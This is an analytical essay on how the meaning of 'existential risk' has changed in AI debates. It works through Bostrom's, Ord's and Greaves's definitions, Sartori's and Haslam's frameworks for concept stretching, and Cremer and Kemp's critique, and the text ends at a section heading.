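# The changing meaning of "existential risk" in debates about AI

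## The term "existential risk" and the ways a term can change meaning

The sentence "AI is an existential risk" currently has at least four meanings. A speaker may mean that AI could kill every human being, or that people could survive but permanently lose most of humanity's potential, for instance under a world government that nobody could ever remove. A columnist who calls AI an existential risk to accountancy, or to one country's democracy, means that the institution could cease to exist. Some essayists mean that people could go on living in comfort while human life loses its meaning.

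The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, meaning roughly what its future could still amount to. His list already included a repressive global regime and the erosion of humanity's core values, neither of which has to kill anybody. The term's later history is therefore only partly a spread from extinction to tyranny, lost values and lost purpose, because some of these meanings were there from the start. Usage has also narrowed. Word Spy's *x-risk*, an entry in a popular dictionary of new words, defines the common abbreviation as a danger that could lead to human extinction, with a first citation from 2007 and no mention of lost potential.

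### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is only the risk that no humans survive. An asteroid impact is the clearest example. Bostrom thought an asteroid would probably have to be more than a kilometer across, and more likely three to ten, to end human life.

Existential risk includes human extinction and also outcomes that people survive but from which humanity never recovers. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend, gives extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples.

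Global catastrophic risk is the risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) point out that wars and plagues have already done harm on that scale more than once. Baum (2009), in a review of their book, reports that they set the threshold at roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage.

An existential catastrophe differs from other global catastrophes in being permanent. Bostrom argued that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover from it. If the same regime had the surveillance technology to put down every future revolt, it would be an existential catastrophe, even though it might kill the same number of people in its first decade.

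Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and an existential catastrophe would usually also be a global catastrophe, but there can be exceptions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of events and any realistic way of regaining it. They allow that disempowered people might be alive and materially prosperous. An existential catastrophe could therefore happen with no deaths and a growing economy, and might not meet a definition of global catastrophe based on deaths and financial losses.

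Claims about extinction and permanent disempowerment also need different amounts of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody survives, given that human populations live far apart, in different circumstances, and that some would adapt. An argument for disempowerment doesn't have to explain this, but it does have to show why people could never regain power. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not enough to establish either outcome.

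Writers on AI have confused these terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds the confusion on both sides of the debate. Joy Buolamwini, who criticizes the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without clearly saying when she changes subject. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who takes the risk seriously, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. This evidence comes from a handful of texts, so it shows that the confusion exists but not how common it is.

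Swoboda and colleagues propose to understand existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction, because the current discussion is mostly about extinction. They know that philosophers use the term more broadly. Their proposal would make many exchanges easier to follow, but a dictatorship that could never be removed would then need a separate term, and readers of the older literature would have to adjust for the change in meaning.

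### Why "existential" invites several readings

Merriam-Webster's *Trending* (2020) defines "existential" as "of, relating to, or affirming existence" and traces the word to the 17th century. That definition doesn't specify whose existence is in question. English speakers usually specify this with a phrase that begins with "to", or leave it to context. The Spectator's *Existential threat* (2015) cites some newspaper examples. The journalist Max Hastings had written that Islamic fanatics "pose no existential threat as did Hitler's Germany", while a letter to the *Times* described terrorists' ideology as an existential threat to Islam itself. Writers on AI tend to omit the phrase because their usual readers know that humanity is meant, but newcomers have to guess.

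Business pages often use "existential" differently from the way it is used in "existential risk". *Get the word out* (2024), a blog post about overuse of the word, gathers Canadian press examples in which accountancy faces an existential threat from the digital economy, Canada Post is in an existential struggle, and downtown Toronto faces an existential crisis because people work from home. The first two uses are still literal, since a profession or a postal service can cease to exist, but the thing under threat is smaller than humanity. It is hard to see how working from home could make downtown Toronto cease to exist, so "existential" seems to mean little more than "very serious" in that example.

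The adjective "existential" gained a second sense in English from existentialism, the philosophical movement that makes individuals responsible for giving their own lives meaning through free choices. Jean-Paul Sartre is its best-known figure. The language blog Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015) explains that an existential threat is a threat to existence, while a person in an existential crisis may feel that life has no purpose. The Spectator dates the word's arrival in English to 1941, about three centuries later than Merriam-Webster does. The later date presumably fits only the philosophical use.

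So the noun after "existential" hints at the sense, with "threat" suggesting survival and "crisis" suggesting meaning. But the hint is weak, as the Toronto headline shows, and "risk" helps even less. Columbia Journalism Review warned journalists that the two senses are hard to separate, and doubted that its own published examples were clear.

Writing about AI now uses both senses, sometimes on the same page. The subheading of Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* describes the risk as "more philosophical than apocalyptic". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, has a section on "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In these scenarios, people are safe and materially comfortable but have lost their purpose because AI does everything better. The heading for these risks includes the phrase "existential purpose", which uses the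 adjective in its philosophical sense. Under the next heading, the chapter covers futures full of terrible suffering and classes them as a special kind of existential risk, using the adjective in its technical sense.

The word "existential" had entered general English well before most people had an opinion about AI. One online dictionary made it the word of the year for 2019, and its editors linked the choice to climate change, gun violence and democratic institutions. Searches there rose by more than 1,000% on June 11 of that year, when Joe Biden called Donald Trump "an existential threat to America". Merriam-Webster saw look-ups jump by 8,000% on October 7, 2020, after Kamala Harris described climate change as an "existential threat" in the vice-presidential debate. These figures measure how many people wanted the word explained, not how often people used it, and they suggest that politicians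 were relying on a word that a good part of the audience felt unsure about.

Complaints about overuse follow the same timeline. The Spectator published one in 2015, and The World Today published *An exponential existential threat to clarity* in 2021, prompted by commentary on the pandemic. In May 2023 the *Washington Post* columnist Charles Lane declared the overuse itself a crisis "of existential proportions". A writer on Oxford University Press's blog agreed in 2024 that the word had become a bit of a buzzword but was not worried about its meaning. On this evidence, "existential" was already used loosely when the AI debate took over the technical term "existential risk", so the debate did not create the looser uses.

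### Sartori: dropping a condition or ignoring it

A term can come to cover more cases without being misused. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, the political scientist Giovanni Sartori (1970) set out a way to tell when a broader use is sound. His colleagues had begun to compare political systems all over the world using terms that earlier scholars had developed from Western experience. There had been about 80 states in 1946, and Sartori expected some 150 before long, so the old terms had to apply to many new cases.

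Sartori uses two standard terms from logic. The extension of a word is the set of things to which it applies. Its intension is the set of properties that a thing must have for the word to apply. One legitimate way to enlarge a word's extension is to openly remove a property from its intension. Sartori takes an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser. "Civil service" presupposes a modern state, so the term is useless for a society without one. "Administration" presupposes less, and "staff" less again, so a scholar can apply "staff" to political arrangements almost anywhere. Each broader term conveys less about the thing described but remains exact.

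Sartori uses the term "conceptual stretching" for applying a word to new cases that lack one of its old properties, without saying that the property has been dropped. For example, the sociologist Reinhard Bendix observed that "village" normally suggests a minimum of cohesion among the inhabitants, and that this cohesion was absent in India. Scholars who call Indian settlements villages stretch the word if they let readers go on assuming the cohesion. They could avoid this by stating that "village" will mean any small rural settlement, cohesive or not.

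Writers on AI can stretch the term "existential risk" in the same two ways. An author might state that the term will cover every global disaster, including those from which humanity would recover. This drops the condition of permanence, but readers can adjust because the author has told them. Another author might call a recoverable disaster existential and then argue that preventing it deserves priority over nearly everything else because nobody could ever undo it. Stretching the term this way does harm because it applies an argument that depends on permanence to a disaster that isn't permanent.

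Sartori also suggests asking what a word excludes. One school of political science explained politics through groups but never said what a group was not, so nothing its members studied could count as a non-group, and the theory gave their research no direction. A writer who uses "existential" for threats to Canada Post, central Toronto and the human species should be able to name a serious threat that is not existential.

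### Haslam: outward and downward

Sartori's distinction concerns how a writer widens a term, while the psychologist Nick Haslam's concerns the direction in which the term widens. In *Concept Creep* (2016), Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm had expanded over recent decades in two directions. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of cases, and vertical creep extends it to milder cases.

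*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how the concept of bullying expanded both outward and downward. In the 1970s, researchers used the term for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. The concept then expanded outward to include adults in workplaces, shunning, and online intimidation. It expanded downward as researchers began to include acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone just as powerful as the perpetrator.

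Haslam thinks creep can be useful as well as harmful. A broader concept of abuse lets people recognize negligent parenting as a problem that needs fixing, but it may also trivialize the most severe cases. Jonathan Haidt, who is much more alarmed by creep, condensed Haslam's article for a wider readership in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (2016). He comments that horizontal creep is often quite reasonable and that vertical creep causes most of the trouble.

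A concept has not necessarily crept just because critics say it has. Haslam and colleagues cite an analysis of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, which found that several harm-related words became more frequent and that some of them broadened in meaning. But they also report a meta-analysis of diagnostic criteria for mental disorders between 1980 and 2013. The analysts found no general trend, although many critics had expected the criteria to loosen overall. The criteria for some disorders, such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did loosen.

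Identifying concept creep requires a baseline. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) explicitly take their baseline for the word "safety" from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that, by this standard, talk of existential risk is itself a horizontal extension of "safety".

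Whether "existential risk" has broadened in meaning depends largely on the baseline. Including a permanent world dictatorship looks like outward creep if the term is assumed to have started out meaning extinction, but Bostrom's 2002 definition already included such an outcome. The historical record favors Bostrom's definition as the baseline for the technical term. To a reader who first met "x-risk" in a dictionary entry about extinction, however, the dictatorship will still feel like an addition.

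### Cause, outcome and thing at risk

Claims about existential risk have three parts that can vary separately, and a new use of the term may be new in any of them:

- the cause, which is whatever brings the disaster about;
- the outcome, which is what happens to the thing under threat, such as extinction, permanent loss of potential or a long but temporary setback;
- the thing at risk, which may be humanity, a country, a profession or one person's life.

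Identifying a new cause adds another existential risk but does not change the conditions for being one, so the term keeps its meaning. Bostrom lists asteroids, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as ways to reach the same outcome. The meaning also stays the same when the new cause is slow. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people delegating one decision after another to AI until they have no realistic way to take the decisions back. This cause is unfamiliar and involves no sudden disaster, but it leads to permanent disempowerment, which they already count as an endpoint.

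Applying the term to a new outcome or a new thing at risk does change its meaning. Bostrom's classification helps show why, because it sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, regardless of their cause. He calls a risk "terminal" if it destroys its targets or cripples them irreversibly, and "endurable" if they can recover or cope. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Calling a conventional world war existential changes the outcome from terminal to endurable, which is vertical creep in Haslam's sense. Calling the decline of accountancy existential keeps the outcome terminal but replaces humanity with a profession as the thing at risk. This second example doesn't fit the scheme perfectly, because Bostrom was classifying harms to groups of people, and the accountants themselves would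 survive.

Some claims cannot be classified until the speaker says more. One is that AI could leave people comfortable but without purpose. Humanity is still the thing at risk, but the outcome is new unless a life without purpose counts as a drastic and permanent loss of potential. Another is that "AI is an existential threat to democracy." If the speaker is worried about one country's elections, the thing at risk is no longer humanity. If they fear a permanent worldwide dictatorship, the claim fits the 2002 definition. If they think weakened democracies will fail to stop a later catastrophe, they are treating the loss of democracy as a cause of that catastrophe.

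## The original definition: extinction or permanent loss of potential

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes more than the human species, although most writers shorten it to "humanity".

The definition comes from Bostrom's grid of risks by scope and intensity, in which an existential risk is both global and terminal. A terminal outcome need not be deadly. His examples include permanent enslavement and, for a single person, permanent brain injury and a life sentence in prison. A prisoner serving life has permanently lost most of the chance to live as he or she would wish. The second half of the definition applies the same idea to humankind.

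Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of that yet, so Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk.

### What the 2002 list already contained

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He defined three of them using the term "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours.

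- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny amount of them.

Bostrom lists world tyranny twice. One of the crunches is a "misguided world government", perhaps a religious or ecological movement, that uses surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible and then halts technological progress. One of the shrieks is a "repressive totalitarian global regime" that has advanced technology but decides to realize only a small part of the good it could do. Bostrom describes how AI might produce such a regime if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose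 its goals, imposing the group's values on everyone else.

The erosion of values is the first entry under whimpers, and Bostrom explains the reasoning in an appendix. AI systems and digital copies of human minds could reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Some would spend resources on things that have value but no economic use, which Bostrom calls hobbies. The rest would spend everything on growth. If property rights held perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, but their share of the total would shrink. Otherwise, they might disappear. A society could protect its hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, might be able to stop the process. He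 presents the argument as a suggestive narrative, not a proof. World government is an awkward possible remedy, because his list of existential risks also includes tyrannies that it could cause.

This entry applies less closely to a possible loss of values in the next few decades, because Bostrom's whimpers happen to a civilization that is already posthuman. Such a loss would still meet the general definition if it were worldwide, drastic and permanent.

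The list includes neither the decline of democracy in one country nor a comfortable life without meaning. Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a contented and tightly managed society, as a case of blocked development, but he doesn't discuss whether the lives in it are empty.

Identifying a shriek requires a view of what is desirable, a problem that Bostrom raised but left open. In his example, if a desirable future has to include most of the people alive today, then a smooth arrival of posthumanity in eighty years would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then.

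### The 2013 revision: technological maturity

The better-known wording comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential for "desirable future development". Bostrom includes "premature" because humanity must end eventually, if only through the physical decay of the universe. If humanity has realized a reasonably large part of its potential by then, he calls the outcome an existential success.

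The grid also changed. The version in a 2008 book, discussed in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015), already had a "transgenerational" scope. By 2013, the widest scope was "pan-generational", meaning that a risk affects all or almost all future generations, and "crushing" had replaced "terminal". The new labels make it clear that most of the loss lies in the future. They also mattered in practice because Bostrom attached a rule of thumb to the concept, "maxipok", which tells altruists to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

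The 2013 classes replace posthumanity with "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Closest entries in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bangs |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering | Crunches |
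| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Shrieks, and the erosion of values by competition |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them permanently | The whimper in which hostile aliens destroy humanity |

A world dictatorship can count as stagnation if it blocks technology, or as flawed realization if it masters technology but uses it badly. In Bostrom's own example of flawed realization, machines replace biological minds and build a rich and capable civilization, but they have no conscious experience, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy it.

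Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgment. Oddly, premature extinction is therefore an existential catastrophe even for someone whose ethics makes it fairly harmless, and so is a society that never reaches technological maturity, even if its members are happy.

### Ord: the destruction of long-term potential

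In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord dropped technological maturity from the definition. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and describes extinction as only the most obvious way for that to happen. He sorts catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

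Ord deliberately leaves vague how much potential must be lost, but he includes a collapse that allows some minor kinds of flourishing, and cases with a remote chance of recovery. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explanatory post that quotes these passages, favors changing the definition to say "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. A permanent loss of, say, a third would then not count as an existential catastrophe.

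An existential catastrophe doesn't have to look like a disaster at the time. If humanity's potential is far greater than what it has achieved, freezing the world in its current state would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child isn't suffering now, but may have lost most of what life could have offered. He also describes dystopias that people would want, such as a world that permanently adopts one fundamentalist religion, or one that deliberately replaces humans with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

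Ord chose not to specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, which leaves the definition incomplete. Other work has tried to complete it.

### Why extinction alone is too narrow

One response would be to drop potential from the definition and count only extinction as existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like the simplicity of that option but use an example to show what it would miss. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses surveillance to make escape impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, even though humanity had lost nearly everything worth having when the regime took over, and after that it was only a matter of time before something caused its extinction.

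In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) adds cases in which extinction comes no earlier than it otherwise would. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilization. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Analysts worry about these outcomes for the same reason they worry about extinction, so Greaves wants a concept that includes them.

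Greaves has some sympathy for the complaint that "existential" is a poor word here, since many of these cases are not obviously about the existence of anything. One possible answer is that they threaten the existence of a flourishing future. Greaves keeps the word mainly for continuity.

### Value lost in fact and value lost in expectation

Suppose an existential catastrophe is any event at least roughly as bad as premature extinction. Greaves first considers judging this by what actually happens, so that an event qualifies if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On this reading, nobody could be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred even after a world dictatorship had taken power, because there would always be some chance of the regime falling early. People could still call the takeover an existential risk, because risk concerns what might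 happen.

A harder case is an ordinary good deed, such as helping someone across the road. This slightly changes the timing of several people's days, and therefore which children they later conceive. If one of the descendants sets up a permanent tyranny a century later, the deed caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd. It wouldn't follow that anyone should stop helping people across roads, since refusing is just as likely to lead to a tyrant.

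Most of the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship is spread over all the time that follows. Requiring the harm to be part of the event itself would therefore rule out these central cases, although it would fit a tsunami, where the deaths are part of what we call the tsunami. This counts against the objection that the help only caused a catastrophe.

Greaves therefore prefers expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Crossing the road barely changes the expected value of the future, but a totalitarian takeover lowers it sharply, even if humanity later gets lucky.

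### The dictatorship with an escape hatch

Greaves mainly tests the word "potential" with the case of a dictatorship that takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humans die out.

If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, the takeover has hardly reduced it, because that future is still possible, just much less likely. Taken literally, this reading means nothing would count as an existential catastrophe. Even after extinction, an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. The obvious response is to ignore possibilities that remote, but then probability becomes part of the definition, and it is hard to see why it should matter only when it is close to zero.

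Another reading takes potential to be the value we should expect if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. Greaves rejects this too, because it excludes scenarios in which humanity acts badly, and many of the scenarios that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, are of this kind. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, means expected value, and that it would be less confusing to use that term.

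Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made a similar argument against the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition. If a regime leaves people a slight chance of escape, its arrival still seems to be an existential catastrophe. But if they do escape, the loss was not permanent. Ord's later book avoids the problem by including cases with a remote chance of recovery, though it doesn't specify how remote the chance must be.

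### The expected-value test

Write E(now) for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value supposing that event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value supposing that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. In Greaves's test, C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X)).

In words, the drop in expected value from C must be more than a fraction α of the drop from painless extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Because the extinction is painless, the comparison counts only the future that humanity would lose, not the suffering of the dying.

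In an example of the test with invented numbers, painless extinction has a value of 0 and the future has an expected value of 1,000 before the takeover. A future under the dictatorship is worth 50, and escape would restore the full 1,000. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 59.5. The loss is 940.5 out of 1,000, or about 94%.

| Event | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Existential at α = 50%? | Existential at α = 90%? |
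|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible war with near-complete recovery | 980 | 2% | No | No |
| Dictatorship with a 30% chance of escape | 335 | 66.5% | Yes | No |
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | 59.5 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| Painless extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent world of torment | −500 | 150% | Yes | Yes |

Two people could agree on every fact and value in the table and still disagree about whether the dictatorship with a 30% chance of escape is existential, only because they chose different thresholds. Greaves accepts this on the grounds that the concept itself is vague in the same way. The last row shows that an outcome can be worse than extinction, which "loss of potential" does not convey very well.

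If people do escape, the expected value rises sharply again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story. The origin of life may have been one. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Under these definitions, the takeover still counts as a catastrophe even if people later escape, and the escape counts as a eucatastrophe.

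They also say that if the regime closes the last escape route, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value disappears. But with the numbers above, expected value falls only 16%, from 59.5 to 50. Their verdict holds only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. If it is worth 1 instead of 50, expected value falls roughly 91%, from about 11 to 1. Yet this second catastrophe destroys only about 1% of what humanity had before the takeover. Because the test measures loss against whatever value is left, two existential catastrophes can differ enormously in size.

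### The secret lock-in

Greaves uses another case to work out what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss. A dictatorship has taken over the world, and powerful AI makes it impossible to remove. Only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. Greaves asks whether it would be an existential catastrophe if everyone else found out the truth.

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the regime can't be removed. Their expected value for the future is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 810. Then they find convincing evidence and become 99% sure. The figure drops to 59.5, a loss of about 93%, so the discovery seems to pass the test even at the higher threshold. But the takeover had already done the damage, and the evidence only revealed it.

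The calculation is mistaken because it treats evidence of a lock-in as if it were a cause of one. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down with your finger won't bring one on. Updating on the discovery, which philosophers call conditioning, is like learning that the barometer fell. Greaves instead uses "counterfactual imaging", which means working out how the future would go if the event happened, without changing what came before it. This is closer to pushing the needle. On this method, if people came across evidence of a lock-in, the chance that there was one would still be 20% and the expected value would stay at 810, so the discovery would not be an existential catastrophe.

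The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe only if we define the event to include the lock-in, even though most people alive at the time don't know about the lock-in. Before the takeover, the future is worth 1,000. If we suppose only that "a dictatorship takes over", with a 20% chance of lock-in, the value falls to 810, a loss of 19%. If we suppose that "a dictatorship takes over and nobody can ever remove it", the value falls to 50, a loss of 95%. Claims about AI and tyranny need the same care, because a speaker may have either description in mind.

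Greaves's preferred version uses evidential probabilities, meaning those that a person's evidence supports. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves considers an objective version that uses the kind of chance a historian might assign to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. It handles the secret lock-in well, since the chance of recovery is tiny whether or not anyone knows it. But someone would have to decide which level of description to use for the chances, and Greaves thinks this makes the definition too complicated.

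Evidential probabilities raise a different problem. If everyone has known for years that a permanent tyranny began in 2010, supposing that it did leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the tyranny seems not to count as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests using the probabilities from before the event.

### What a permanence condition does

The expected-value test, as stated so far, doesn't require a loss to be permanent. Greaves uses a deliberately unrealistic case to show why this might matter. In this century, a powerful sadist creates more people than are expected to live in all the time after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and from 2200 life goes on as it would have otherwise.

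Suppose that, in the invented units, the suffering of the sadist's victims is worth −1,500 and the rest of the future is worth 1,000. The total is −500, the same as in the permanent world of torment. Both are existential catastrophes unless the definition requires permanence, in which case only the permanent world of torment is. Greaves makes this condition precise by asking, for each later date, how much value the future from that date onward has lost. The sadist's victims make no difference to the value of the future from 2200 onward. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape still qualifies as an existential catastrophe, because at the moment of takeover every later stretch of the future looks much worse than it did before.

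Greaves's preferred definition includes the condition that the event must permanently remove a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The reason is practical, since the cases that worry people involve a future that stays bad, and a narrower definition keeps attention on them. Excluding the sadist's act does not make it less terrible. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters most could reasonably object that a term for the worst possible events should include it.

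### Whose values fill in the definition?

All of these definitions except the one based on extinction refer to value, potential or desirable development. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that such terms tie the study of existential risk to the moral views of a small group. They call those views the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three parts: transhumanism, which places value on technologically enhanced forms of life; total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, which gives the far future priority in at least some important choices.

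Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years, without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification this is permanent stagnation, and therefore an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Bostrom describes the classes as "of comparable seriousness", so he can't defend the grouping as neutral about how bad each outcome is. He calls the criterion for stagnation descriptive, but choosing technological maturity as the thing humanity must not miss was a value judgment.

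Cremer and Kemp have less evidence about how unusual that judgment is. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. But a person can reject consequentialism and still think it a tragedy if humanity stops developing. Bostrom argues that other moral outlooks also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophe, such as loyalty to a project that earlier generations began. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons support concern about extinction more clearly than concern about missing a vast technological future. They also acknowledge that researchers need to learn much more about what people want from the far future.

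Anyone who uses the more abstract definitions can reply, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, that "value" means whatever we care about, so a person who cares about equality or virtue can put those into the formula. Bostrom compares "existential risk" to "democracy", a word people manage to use despite hard cases. A black hole isn't a democracy, whatever your politics, but some real governments are impossible to classify without taking a position on what matters.

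In a revised version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a more abstract definition can be worse. Bostrom's commitment to technology is explicit, so readers can reject it, but a definition in terms of "potential" may bring in the same commitment unnoticed. They also argue that Ord's plan for humanity is circular. The plan is to reach safety from existential risk first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what humanity's potential is, but people would need to decide what that potential is before they could know it was safe.

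People can agree that some futures would be terrible without agreeing on which would be best. Cremer and Kemp concede this about extinction, and say that an asteroid strike might remove many plausibly good options at once. Bostrom goes further and argues that, because our present ideas about value may be confused, we should preserve humanity's ability to work out what is valuable and to act on it. That gives people with very different values a common reason to oppose a permanent dictatorship, which would take away that ability.

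The original definition doesn't settle cases in which every course of action rules out some possible future. To a transhumanist, slowing down technology puts the best futures at risk, while other people see the risk in speeding it up. Surveillance is a clearer example. Bostrom later proposed extreme surveillance to prevent catastrophes, and Cremer and Kemp criticize the proposal because an authoritarian state could take over the system. Bostrom had noted in 2013 that monitoring the whole world's population would itself create a serious existential risk without adequate safeguards. Whether such a system reduces existential risk overall depends on how likely each disaster is and how bad one thinks a safe but closely watched world would be.

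People with different values can apply the same definition and reach opposite verdicts. Someone who hopes for vast numbers of flourishing lives across the galaxy may judge that the billion years of sustainable life on Earth loses nearly all the value of the future, while someone who cares most about fairness and living within natural limits may think it close to the best that humanity could do. Neither has stretched the definition. In Sartori's terms, they share the intension of "existential catastrophe" but disagree about its extension.

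The formula fails for people who think the expected future is worse than extinction. Suppose a person expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness and puts its value at −100, with painless extinction still at 0. Then E(now) − E(X) is −100, and with α at 50%, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if E(now) − E(C) is greater than −50. An event that changes nothing gives 0, so it would count. Greaves recognizes that people who don't think extinction is very bad would need a different benchmark, and expects that many of them would still want a term for outcomes such as a permanent tyranny.

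Greaves points out that a purely descriptive definition would still leave people disagreeing about how bad existential catastrophes are, even though they would agree on which events qualify. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are extremely bad but disagree about which events count as one. This difference matters when people compare probability estimates. Two people who each put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% are making roughly the same claim. If each puts existential risk from AI at 5%, one may be counting a stagnant but pleasant world that the other would welcome.

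Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the causes and probabilities of extinction and global catastrophe, using scientific methods as far as possible. The ethics of extinction and the ethics of different forms of society would be separate inquiries. This division would make estimates of extinction easier to compare and check. It works less well for permanent dictatorship, which would fall mainly under the ethics of society, even though whether AI could keep a regime in power forever is as much a factual question as whether a virus could kill everyone.

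## Whose survival counts: humans or any intelligent successor

Bostrom uses "Earth-originating intelligent life" to mean more than people. In the 2013 paper he explains that "humanity" does not refer to the species *Homo sapiens*, and that "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A machine could meet that description. His research center at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, said more bluntly in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that people could replace themselves with intelligent machines without this necessarily being an existential catastrophe, although it might be one if the machines had far worse lives than humans do.

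In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called a risk global if it affected the whole of humankind "(and our successors)". Just after defining existential risk, though, he described it as a risk where "humankind as a whole is imperiled", which a reader could fairly take to be about human beings. Torres noticed in 2015 that the paper defined the term in more than one way. Ord's definition is just as broad. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he asks readers to include in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to.

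Who has to survive is a separate question from whose welfare counts. Ord says that the value of what we do depends partly on its effects on non-humans. Bostrom suggests that a technologically mature civilization might count as a flawed realization if it never helped animals suffering in the wild. So animal welfare can affect whether a future is good, but the extinction of elephants would not be an existential catastrophe.

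### Greaves's argument against a species boundary

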